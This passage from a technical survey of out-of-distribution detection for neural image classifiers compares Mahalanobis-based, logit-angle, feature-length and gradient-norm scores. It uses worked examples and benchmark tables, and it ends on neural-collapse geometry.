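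The method assumes that the ID features of each class form a single Gaussian cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Lee and colleagues argue that because the Gaussian model leads to the softmax, features trained with a softmax "might" also be Gaussian. But many non-Gaussian models lead to the same softmax, because multiplying every class density by the same function of h leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

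They also tested the model by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this matched the accuracy of the softmax classifier, which is evidence that the estimated means and covariance can tell classes apart. But comparing an image's distances to the class means cancels the quadratic term, so the test can't show whether the model correctly describes the density of ID features, which detection depends on.

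### The original results

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic distance. One changes each pixel of the input slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, which in their experiments helped separate ID from OOD images. The other takes a weighted sum of distances measured at several layers of the network. The table gives their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD images. ODIN is an earlier detector that changes the input in a similar way and applies a high temperature to the softmax.

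| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.53 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 13.45 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 45.49 | 93.92 |
| With changed inputs | 7.74 | 98.30 |
| With several layers | 8.55 | 98.37 |
| With both | 3.58 | 99.14 |

The distance alone clearly improved on MSP but did much worse than ODIN. Most of the gain came from the additions, which had settings to tune. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they tested on, which a real user would not have.

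They also tried tuning on adversarial examples instead, which are ID images altered to make the classifier fail. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with LSUN scenes as the OOD images, this raised FPR95 from 9.1% to 43.4% and lowered AUROC from 98.2% to 82.3%. That AUROC was still higher than MSP's 75.8%, but only slightly higher than ODIN's 81.9%. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), later work has mostly dropped the extra layers and uses only the features just before the logits.

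### Energy, density and GEM

Liu and colleagues argued that the energy score tracks how probable an input is. Under the Gaussian model, the formula for log p(h) shows that this is true only if the quadratic term is the same for every input. In the one-dimensional example, the quadratic term is the same only for inputs at equal distances from zero.

Morteza and Li turned this into a general counterexample. Under the Gaussian model, the logits −½D_k² differ from the linear logits w_k·h + b_k, the kind an ordinary last layer produces, by a quadratic term that is the same for all classes. Both sets therefore give identical class probabilities and an identical training loss, but only the first set's LSE equals the log density up to a constant. Low training loss therefore can't guarantee that energy follows density.

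Their alternative, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), computes the energy score from the first set:

GEM = log Σ_k exp(−½D_k²).

If the features are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the classes are equally common, GEM ranks inputs exactly by their density. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the nearest class, GEM adds up the contributions of all classes. In the example, h = 0 and h = 4 are equally far from their nearest mean, but GEM is −1.31 at h = 0, where both classes contribute equally, and −2.00 at h = 4. With thresholds that accept 95% of ID features, GEM accepts h = 0 and the Mahalanobis detector rejects it.

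These differences rarely matter in a real feature space. GEM exceeds −½ times the smallest squared distance by at most log K, which is 4.61 for a hundred classes. For a Gaussian class with 512-dimensional features, half the squared distance has a mean of 256 and a standard deviation of 16, so this gap is usually small compared with the variation between inputs.

Morteza and Li's experiments, which used the same WideResNet setting and six OOD test sets as Liu and colleagues, support this. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM, 57.01% for the Mahalanobis distance and 73.60% for energy. With CIFAR-10, energy had the lowest FPR95, at 33.01%, compared with 36.96% for the Mahalanobis distance and 37.21% for GEM, but its AUROC was about 1.4 points lower than theirs. Using the class means and covariance helped a good deal on CIFAR-100. Replacing the nearest class with a sum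 over classes made almost no difference on either dataset.

Morteza and Li also used simulated features to study what makes detection hard. They placed the class means at equal distances from the origin, at right angles to one another, and centred the OOD features on the origin. Each class mean is then closer to the origin than to any other class mean. Adding a class therefore raises the average unlogged score of OOD features more than that of ID features from the other classes, and FPR95 rose as the number of classes increased from 10 to 100. FPR95 also rose with the number of feature entries when the means stayed the same distance from the origin.

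### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Even a perfect estimate of ID density can be a poor detector, because OOD inputs may land where ID features are fairly dense. If the density of OOD features were known, the best score would be the ratio of the two densities. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, approximate such a ratio without OOD data. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, with the global mean μ_G and its own covariance Σ_0. The relative Mahalanobis distance to class k is

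D_k² − D_0², where D_0² = (h − μ_G)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_G),

and the score is the negative of the smallest value over the classes. Up to a constant and a factor of two, this is the log of the density under the best-fitting class divided by the density under the single broad Gaussian.

Extending the one-dimensional example shows why the subtraction helps with near-OOD inputs. The first entry of the feature again has class means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, and we add 100 entries that have the same distribution in every class, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the first entry is 2 for an ID feature and 0 for an OOD feature, it adds 0 to the ID feature's squared distance and 4 to the OOD feature's. The other 100 entries add about 100 to each, with a standard deviation of 14, so random variation easily hides the difference of 4.

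In the single Gaussian, the first entry has mean 0 and variance 5. The other entries have the same mean and variance as within each class, so their contributions to D_k² and D_0² are equal and cancel. The relative distances are −0.8 for the ID feature and 4 for the OOD feature. In a similar simulation, Ren and colleagues found that AUROC rose from 83.13% to 100%.

The same pattern appeared in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. OOD features were clearly further from the class means than ID features along the 120 directions in which features varied most within classes. The average distances were similar along the remaining directions, but together these directions contributed a large part of the total distance. Subtracting D_0² reduced the contribution of these remaining directions to nearly zero and raised AUROC from about 75% to 81%.

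The relative distance is also related to MSP. Under the Gaussian model with equally common classes, MSP is proportional to the density of the predicted class divided by the density of the mixture of all classes. The relative distance keeps the numerator but replaces the mixture with one broad Gaussian. This makes a large difference far from the data. At h = 10 in one dimension, MSP is practically 1, while the relative distance is 64 − 20 = 44, which marks the input as unfamiliar.

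This relationship fits the near-OOD results on networks trained from scratch, where the relative distance beat the plain distance every time but was never far ahead of MSP. In the genomics task, a classifier of bacterial DNA has to detect bacteria that were not in its training data.

| Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
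| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Genomics | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |

The gains were larger for networks pre-trained on other data and not yet adapted to the task. On a test of recognising requests outside a fixed list of intents, AUROC for the language model BERT rose from 75.48% to 91.98%. The advantage mostly disappeared after the networks were fine-tuned on the ID classes. A ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 94.42% with the plain distance and 93.09% with the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes directions that don't distinguish classes, which would leave the subtraction little to correct. Genomics was the exception, where the relative distance raised AUROC from 55.87% to 72.04%.

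Because the relative distance cancels the shared directions, it misses OOD inputs that are unusual only along those directions, where both distances rise by the same amount. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) keeps the distance and changes the covariance instead. In near-OOD tests on a ResNet-18, this raised the average AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance from 68.78% to 79.83%. The adjustment also improved the relative distance.

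### Replacing the Gaussian

Features need not be Gaussian at all. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *CONJNORM*, start from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the gamma distribution. A theorem they build on states that each member has the form

p(h | k) = exp(−d(h, μ_k) − g(h)),

where d is a Bregman divergence, a generalised distance derived from a convex function. A different convex function gives a different divergence and so a different shape of cluster. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance is one example.

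To keep the search manageable, Peng and colleagues consider only functions of the form ½‖h‖_s², where ‖h‖_s is computed by raising the absolute value of each entry of h to the power s, adding the results, and taking the s-th root. They choose s by setting r, where 1/r + 1/s = 1. When r = 2, the divergence is half the ordinary squared distance. Their best results came with r between 2 and 3, which puts s between 1.5 and 2 and gives a single extreme entry less influence than it has in the squared distance.

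They leave out g(h) because it doesn't depend on the class. But the quadratic term in the softmax derivation doesn't depend on the class either, and leaving it out made the energy score fail at h = 10. Without g(h), rescaling still gives a usable density, but it may not be the one in the theorem.

The rescaling requires the partition function, Φ(k) = ∫ exp(−d(h, μ_k)) dh, which makes the density of each class integrate to one. For Gaussians with a shared covariance it is the same for every class, so GEM can ignore it. In general it differs between classes and has no simple formula. Peng and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling, which averages the integrand over sampled points after dividing each value by the sampling density at that point. They sample 10% of the training features and treat the sampling density as uniform, so the estimate is proportional to the average of exp(−d)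 over those features. The estimator would be unbiased, as they describe it, only if training features were spread evenly through the space, but they are clustered.

The detector nonetheless did well in the paper's tests. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 28.27%, compared with 49.31% for GEM and 55.37% for the Mahalanobis distance. On MobileNetV2 with ImageNet-1K, it was 37.04%, compared with 59.39% for GEM and 63.60% for the Mahalanobis distance.

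These results are weaker evidence against the Gaussian than they look. Peng and colleagues use the case r = 2 to show that a Gaussian is not the best choice, but that case corresponds to clusters with equal spread in every direction, not to a full covariance matrix. The baseline results are also hard to reconcile. On ImageNet textures, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 33.06% and GEM had 86.22%, even though the two scores can differ by at most log 1,000, or 6.91, when they use the same features and covariance. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how the baselines were implemented.

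### A thousand classes and uneven feature lengths

In the same experiments, the Mahalanobis distance did better than MSP on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 82.73% against 74.36%, but worse on ImageNet-1K, with 71.01% against 79.00%. The number of classes can't fully explain this, because the distance works well on some ImageNet networks. Müller and Hein compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD images cleaned of ImageNet classes. A ViT trained with augreg, a recipe that combines data augmentation and regularisation, had an FPR95 of 31.3%, while a SwinV2 had 58.2% despite being a more accurate classifier.

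They traced the difference to feature lengths. In a high-dimensional Gaussian cluster, nearly all features have almost the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The augreg ViT's feature lengths roughly matched what a Gaussian model predicts. The SwinV2's varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them, so neither the Gaussian shape nor the shared covariance fitted well.

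A small example shows how uneven feature lengths cause errors. Suppose features of class A have a length of about 10 and a sideways standard deviation of 1, while those of class B have a length of about 50 and a sideways standard deviation of 5. If the classes are equally common, the shared variance is (1 + 25)/2 = 13. An OOD feature five units to the side of A's mean is five of A's standard deviations away, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 25/13, or 1.9. An ordinary member of B, ten units from its mean, has a squared distance of 100/13, or 7.7, so the detector wrongly ranks it as more likely to be OOD.

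Müller and Hein found this pattern in the SwinV2, where inputs with longer features tended to get larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short features, so the detector accepted them. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short features too, which explains why the detector can miss them even though they look easy to reject.

Mahalanobis++ fixes this by dividing every feature vector by its length, both before estimating the means and covariance and when scoring a new input. In the example, both classes then have a length of about 1 and a sideways standard deviation of about 0.1, so one covariance fits both. On the SwinV2, normalisation reduced a measure of how far class variances deviate from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. In 17 tests with synthetic noise images, FPR95 was above 10% in ten with the plain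 distance and in none with the normalised distance.

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives FPR95, averaged over five OOD test sets, for some of them and for the whole group. The first three networks listed were pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative | Relative++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 35.5 | 41.6 | 26.7 | 36.9 | 30.6 |
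| DeiT3-B | 55.9 | 54.7 | 39.8 | 32.5 | 37.9 | 32.7 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 46.5 | 33.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 49.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 | 70.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.3 | 95.5 | 44.5 | 90.2 | 63.7 |
| Average of 44 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 38.9 |

Normalisation improved the plain distance on 41 of the 44 networks, and Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average FPR95 of the methods tested. It remains a common starting point, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on it by also using the distances to classes other than the nearest. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.52% to 44.13%.

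Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths were already regular, so normalisation had little to correct. The third was the ordinary ResNet-50. Normalisation also made the relative distance worse on that network and on the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, where it raised FPR95 by 11 and 13 points. Uneven lengths are therefore a common cause of failure, but evening them out doesn't help every network.

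## Separating the logit into angle and length

Mahalanobis++ improves a distance score by removing feature length from it. A detector can also remove feature length from the logit, which without its bias is ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k. The cosine measures how closely the direction of the feature h matches that of the class's weight vector w_k, while the feature's length ‖h‖ is the same for every class.

### Decoupling the maximum logit

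Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, score the two parts separately:

MaxCosine = max_k cos θ_k

MaxNorm = ‖h‖

The decomposition leaves out the weight length because it becomes almost equal across classes late in training. The maximum logit is then proportional to MaxCosine times MaxNorm, so a long feature vector can make up for a poor match in direction. If the cosine is 20% below normal, a feature vector 25% longer than normal still gives a normal logit.

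Their detector, decoupling MaxLogit (DML), replaces the product with a weighted sum:

DML = λ·MaxCosine + MaxNorm.

Cosines never exceed 1, while lengths can be much larger, so Zhang and Xiang first divide each score by its sum over the ID data. Dividing by the average would give the same ranking. Suppose ID inputs have an average cosine of 0.8 and an average length of 10, and an OOD input has a cosine of 0.6 and a length of 15. The product is 8 for a typical ID input and 9 for the OOD input, so the OOD input wrongly scores higher. Dividing by the averages gives values of 1 and 1 for the typical ID input, and 0.75 and 1.5 for the OOD input. With λ = 1, the sums are 2 and 2.25, still in the wrong order. With λ = 4, they are 5 and 4.5, which is the correct order.

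For inputs close to the ID averages, λ = 1 gives nearly the same ranking as the maximum logit, because (1 + a)(1 + b) is close to 1 + a + b when a and b are small. A larger λ therefore gives the angle more weight than the maximum logit does.

Choosing λ requires some OOD examples. Zhang and Xiang tune it by measuring how well DML detects images of Gaussian noise. Noise is easy to produce, but a weight tuned on it may not suit photographs of unknown objects.

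The table gives their AUROCs for CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD test sets. All three networks are WRN-40-2, a small WideResNet, trained with different losses. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Centre loss adds a penalty for features that lie far from their class mean.

| Training loss | MSP | MaxCosine | MaxNorm | Maximum logit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
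| Cross-entropy | 76.21 | 81.78 | 56.93 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
| Focal loss | 82.06 | 81.52 | 43.85 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Centre loss | 74.92 | 78.96 | 64.88 | 78.98 | 80.34 |

Zhang and Xiang conclude that the maximum logit works mainly because of MaxCosine and that MaxNorm limits its performance. Results from the standard cross-entropy network fit this well, since MaxCosine alone beats the maximum logit and MaxNorm alone is only slightly better than chance.

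On the focal-loss network, MSP beats both MaxCosine and the maximum logit. Unlike MaxCosine, MSP also depends on how far the other logits lie below the top one. On the centre-loss network, MaxCosine and the maximum logit are practically tied. The results therefore support the claim that the angle was much more informative than the length in these networks, but not that it is generally the best score to take from the logits.

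On the focal-loss network, MaxNorm's AUROC is below 50%, so OOD features are usually longer than ID features. Adding MaxNorm still raised AUROC from 81.52% to 83.14%. This can happen if features that match no class well tend to be longer. OOD features would then be longer overall, but among inputs with the same cosine, ID features could be longer.

DML's advantage over the maximum logit is less clear at the usual threshold. On the cross-entropy network, DML raised average FPR95 from 73.09% to 73.98%. The cropped LSUN scenes caused the increase, with FPR95 rising from 42.50% to 60.28%. Length is probably a useful signal for those images. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, DML raised AUROC from 86.60% to 87.28% and lowered FPR95 from 61.16% to 54.74%.

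### Clustering and the two parts

Zhang and Xiang also asked what kind of feature space each part needs. They used two measures of clustering, both computed on training features. The first, within-class feature convergence (WFC), compares the spread within classes to the spread between them:

WFC = trace(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K.

Σ_W is the covariance of features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is used here in place of division. For two one-dimensional classes with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, Σ_W is 1 and Σ_B is 4, so WFC is 0.125. In real networks, WFC can be in the thousands because it also counts directions in which the class means hardly differ.

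The second measure, CFC, shows how well each class's mean aligns with its weight vector. It rescales both to a comparable size and sums the distances between them across classes. Lower values mean tighter classes for WFC and better alignment for CFC.

"Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection" predicts that tight classes help MaxNorm, since features that lie close together have similar lengths, and that good alignment helps MaxCosine. It tests this on networks trained with different losses and with either the usual linear last layer or a cosine classifier. The cosine classifier's logits are 40 times the cosine, so a feature's length doesn't affect the cross-entropy loss.

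| Last layer | Loss | WFC | MaxNorm AUROC | CFC | MaxCosine AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 3778 | 56.93 | 0.789 | 81.78 |
| Linear | Focal | 4115 | 43.85 | 0.75 | 81.52 |
| Linear | Centre | 2106 | 64.88 | 0.69 | 78.96 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 396 | 76.39 | 0.618 | 84.14 |
| Cosine | Focal | 554 | 69.85 | 0.47 | 90.90 |
| Cosine | Centre | 251 | 89.85 | 1.17 | 77.40 |

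With the cosine classifier, centre loss gives the tightest classes and the best MaxNorm results, and focal loss gives the best alignment and the best MaxCosine results. Zhang and Xiang also found that MaxNorm improved with tightness and MaxCosine with alignment when they varied the settings of the losses.

Across all six networks, MaxNorm performs better when WFC is lower. But among the three with ordinary linear classifiers, MaxCosine performs worse when alignment is better. Good alignment in an existing linear classifier therefore doesn't imply that MaxCosine will work well.

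The link between WFC and MaxNorm also needs an assumption about OOD inputs, because similar ID lengths make detection easier only if OOD features are shorter. Neither measure covers OOD features. The paper's theoretical result shows that both measures can reach zero when the cross-entropy loss reaches its lower bound, but it doesn't establish where OOD features lie.

DML+, a version of DML that requires retraining, adds MaxCosine from a network trained with focal loss to MaxNorm from a network trained with centre loss. Both networks use cosine classifiers. DML+ reached an AUROC of 91.57% on CIFAR-100.

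### Class means instead of weight vectors

*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measures the angle between the feature vector h and each class mean μ_k. Its score, class typical matching (CTM), is max_k cos(μ_k, h).

Cosine similarity with the class means can rank features differently from MaxCosine, which uses the weight vectors. Under the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector, w_k = Σ⁻¹μ_k, so the weight vector gives less weight to entries that vary a lot within classes. Suppose a class has mean (3, 3), with a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. Its weight vector is then (0.33, 3), which has a cosine of 0.78 with the class mean and 0.99 with a feature at (0, 3). MaxCosine would therefore rank (0, 3) as more familiar than the class mean itself. Cosine similarity with the class mean gives the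 opposite order, with 1 for the mean and 0.71 for (0, 3).

Nguyen and colleagues compared both cosines with the unmodified network's score. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD test sets.

| Network and training set | Unmodified | Cosine to weights | Cosine to means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.29 | 92.49 | 92.49 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.39 | 79.77 | 86.95 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.62 | 94.40 | 96.40 |
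| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.28 | 75.01 | 89.11 |

The cosine to the weights helped on the WideResNets but lowered AUROC by five points on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. This is further evidence against a general rule that removing length improves a logit score. Switching from weights to means raised AUROC by 14 points on the same DenseNet, so the reference direction mattered more on that network than whether the score included length.

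On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, CTM had an average FPR95 of about 39%, compared with 58.05% for the maximum logit. CTM requires labelled training features to compute the class means, while MaxCosine requires only the network. Classifying images by their cosine to these means would have lowered the DenseNet's CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.08% to 71.66%, but the original network can still do the classification. Some later scores also subtract the global mean before measuring the angle.

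### Scaling each class's logit

Ravikumar and Roy (2022), in *Norm-Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep length in the score and correct for differences between classes. (The "norm" in the name refers to normalisation.) They found that the same logit can be typical of one class and unusual for another. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a logit of 20 was about twice as common among images assigned to one class as among images assigned to another. Their method standardises each class's logit before the softmax:

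z′_k = (z_k − m_k) / s_k,

where m_k and s_k are the mean and standard deviation of that logit over the training set. The score is the maximum softmax probability of the new logits.

Guarrera and colleagues address a similar problem with class-wise thresholds, which leave the scores unchanged. Norm-scaling also changes the gaps between logits. Ravikumar and Roy describe it as a form of temperature scaling that needs no tuning. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, norm-scaling raised the average AUROC of MSP from 66.45% to 89.31%, while class-wise thresholds gave 75.42%. With SVHN as the training set, however, norm-scaling lowered AUROC from 92.35% to 91.81% and raised FPR95 from 26.60% to 33.95%.

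These gains aren't directly comparable with those of the other scores. The method updates the means and standard deviations after each test input, and the test stream mixed ID and OOD images in random order, so an image's score depended on the images before it, including OOD ones. Some of the improvement may come from this access to the test data, and a stream with few OOD inputs could give different results.

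### GradNorm

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed GradNorm, a detector that gives length an explicit role. GradNorm computes a gradient for each test input and uses the gradient's size as the score, without updating the network.

The gradient comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/K, and the softmax output p. This measures how far the output is from uniform:

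D(u‖p) = −log K − (1/K) Σ_k log p_k.

Since log p_k = z_k − LSE(z), the divergence is the normalising term minus the average logit, minus a constant:

D(u‖p) = LSE(z) − (1/K) Σ_k z_k − log K.

The derivative of LSE(z) with respect to z_k is p_k, so the derivative of the whole expression is p_k − 1/K. Each logit is w_k·h + b_k, so the gradient with respect to the weight vector w_k is

(p_k − 1/K) h.

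GradNorm adds up the absolute values of all the entries of these gradients. Each entry is a product of one factor that depends only on the class and one that depends only on the position in the feature, so the sum factorises:

Σ_k Σ_i |p_k − 1/K| |h_i| = ‖h‖₁ · V, where V = Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|.

Here ‖h‖₁ is the L1 length, the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries. V is the softmax output's departure from uniform.

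The two toy cat images from earlier have the same softmax output, so V is about 1.21 for both. Their features, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 4), have L1 lengths of 3 and 7. GradNorm is therefore 3.6 for the first and 8.4 for the second, and length accounts for the whole difference.

V resembles MSP but differs on ambiguous images. The differences p_k − 1/K add up to zero, so V is twice the total amount by which probabilities exceed 1/K. If only the top class exceeds 1/K, V is 2(MSP − 1/K) and rises and falls with MSP. But if a thousand-class network splits its probability equally between two dog breeds, MSP falls to 0.5, while V is 1.996, almost the same as the 1.998 it would be if one breed had all the probability.

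Huang and colleagues tested each factor on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet-1K, averaging over four OOD test sets.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| Energy | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| L1 length | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| V | 73.18 | 81.66 |
| GradNorm | 54.70 | 86.31 |

The product did much better than either factor alone, so length and softmax output gave partly independent information on this network. GradNorm was less effective on larger networks. Its AUROC fell from 84.63% on the standard-width ResNetv2-101 to 78.89% on a version three times as wide.

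Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, pointed out that this detector doesn't need gradients, since a forward pass already provides h and p. They also noted that V is twice the total variation distance from uniform, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They multiplied several output scores by the L1 length to see when length helps.

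Multiplying by length lowered the average AUROC of every score on six pairings of MNIST digits, SVHN and CIFAR-10. V alone averaged 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet, using the same network as Huang and colleagues, multiplying by length raised V from 81.6% to 86.4% and energy from 82.7% to 87.9%. Energy times length was more accurate than GradNorm, even though energy already tends to grow with length and the product therefore gives length extra weight. Of the four scores, only the sum of squared probabilities got worse on ImageNet, falling from 79.9% to 74.8%.

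Nguyen and colleagues used the same gradient to justify CTM, but compared its direction for a test feature and a class mean. Because the gradient factorises, the cosine between the two gradients is the cosine between the features times the cosine between the outputs' differences from the uniform distribution. If the features are nearly at right angles, changing the weights to lower the network's confidence on the class mean will have little effect on its confidence on the test input. This explains what the cosine measures, but experiments are needed to show whether it is lower for OOD inputs.

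### Why ID features are often longer

One explanation for long ID features is that cross-entropy training rewards long features on the training data. If the network classifies an image correctly and the biases are zero, lengthening the image's feature raises the probability of the correct class. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, consider this explanation incomplete. When they trained a network with weight decay, its features became shorter overall, but its ID features were still longer than its OOD features.

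One explanation is that the feature vector's length is a form of confidence. Suppose that, at the last hidden layer, each entry of a class's weight vector is replaced with +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. The dot product of these signs with the feature vector is the logit of a simplified classifier. In a network with ReLU activations, no feature entry is negative. If the feature vector is active only where its class has positive weights, every active entry is multiplied by +1, so the simplified logit equals the vector's L1 length.

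For example, suppose a class has weights (1.5, 0.8, −0.7, −1.2) and an ID image has the feature (3, 2, 0, 0). The simplified logit is 3 + 2 = 5, which equals the feature's L1 length. Park and colleagues found that the gap between the two quantities shrank as a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10.

The argument explains why ID features are long better than it explains why OOD features are short. An OOD feature of (2, 2, 2, 2) doesn't match this class, so its simplified logit is 0, but its L1 length is 8, which is longer than the ID feature. OOD features are reliably shorter only if they also don't activate many entries that don't match the same class.

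Another experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on which classes are used. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of labels. Length separated the training images from OOD images even when the labels were random, but not when every image had the same label. With random labels, however, length didn't separate new ID images from OOD images. It did when images with the same label were related, either as the same kind of object or as altered copies of one image.

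Park and colleagues also argue that length misses the evidence from switched-off neurons. A familiar image should switch some neurons on and others off, but ReLU sets those that are off to zero, so they add nothing to the length. Their negative-aware norm (NAN) divides the L1 length by the number of nonzero entries, which gives the average value of the active entries. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 92.40% to 94.90%. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K with a contrastive loss, it raised AUROC from 57.99% to 92.32%. In that model, the OOD features were about as long as the ID features but had more active entries, with lower values.

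### When length misleads

The usefulness of length varies widely between networks. In Zhang and Xiang's tests, GradNorm had an AUROC of 52.8% on the standard CIFAR-100 network, close to chance. On their ImageNet ResNet-50 it reached 87.63%, slightly above DML, and its FPR95 was 14 points lower than DML's. ImageNet's larger number of classes can't fully explain the difference, since length alone was close to chance on the contrastive ImageNet network.

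Müller and Hein dispute that ID features are generally longer than OOD features. They attribute the earlier findings mostly to simple networks and very long training, and they found off-the-shelf ImageNet networks in which OOD features can be longer. On such networks, a score that increases with feature length favours the OOD inputs.

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that feature length can be a better indicator of OOD inputs at an earlier block of layers than at the last one. A 2022 version of the paper chooses the block using artificial OOD images made from ID images. It also cautions that unfamiliar images can activate a network's filters, so their features may not be short.

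An unusual feature length can cause opposite errors in different detectors. Müller and Hein multiplied the OOD features of a SwinV2 by a constant and found that the plain Mahalanobis distance detected them better when they were longer and worse when they were shorter. A logit score does the opposite, because scaling up a feature also scales up its positive logits, apart from the bias. The plain single-colour images that the Mahalanobis detector misses can therefore still get a low maximum logit.

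Removing length avoids both errors, but directions can still be compared in different ways. CTM weights all deviations from the class mean's direction equally, while Mahalanobis++ also accounts for the covariance. Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis++ outperformed cosine similarity in all their comparisons.

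## Distance to class weight vectors under neural collapse

A cosine score can use either the weight vectors or the class means as its reference directions, and the results can differ widely. In a classifier trained for long enough, the two sets of directions tend to coincide once the global mean μ_G is subtracted from the features. This is part of a pattern called neural collapse, which several detectors use to predict where ID features should lie.

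### The geometry of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall in this phase, because the probability of the correct class can always move closer to 1. Four properties emerged together:

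1. The training features of each class converge on their class mean.
2. Seen from the global mean, the class means become equally distant and spread out as widely as possible.
3. Each class's weight vector points from the global mean towards that class's mean.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the feature.

With three classes and two feature entries, the result can be drawn on paper. In this example, the global mean is at (3, 3), and an arrow runs from it to each class mean. After collapse, the arrows are equally long and 120 degrees apart, for example (2, 0) for cat, (−1, 1.73) for dog and (−1, −1.73) for horse. All the training cats have features at (5, 3), the tip of the cat arrow, and the cat weight vector is parallel to that arrow.

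The angle depends on the number of classes. If the K classes are equally common, their arrows sum to zero. The squared length of that sum is KR² + K(K − 1)R² cos θ, where R is the length of each arrow and θ is the angle between any two. Setting this to zero gives

cos θ = −1/(K − 1).

The angle between any two class weight vectors is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and just over 90 degrees for a thousand. This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so a network with a thousand classes needs a feature vector with at least 999 entries.

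The fourth property largely follows from the others. The squared distance from a feature to a class mean is

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² + R² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_k − μ_G).

Only the last term differs between classes, so the nearest mean is the one whose arrow has the largest inner product with h − μ_G. If the weight vectors are parallel to the arrows and equally long, and the biases give every class the same logit at the global mean, then the class with the nearest mean also has the largest logit.

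### From class means to weight vectors

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Litian Liu and Yao Qin, posted in 2023 and published in 2025) uses this geometry to build a detector called NCI (neural collapse inspired). It proves that, under neural collapse, h − μ_G converges to a multiple of w_k for a training image of class k.

Under neural collapse, the average squared distance between training features and their class means goes to zero. Since squared distances are non-negative and the training set is finite, each distance must also go to zero, so each training feature h approaches its own class mean μ_k.

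Second, subtracting μ_G from both sides shows that h − μ_G approaches μ_k − μ_G.

Third, μ_k − μ_G and w_k come to point in the same direction. Two vectors with the same direction differ only by a scale factor, so μ_k − μ_G approaches λ_k w_k, with λ_k = ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ / ‖w_k‖. Putting the steps together,

h − μ_G → λ_k w_k.

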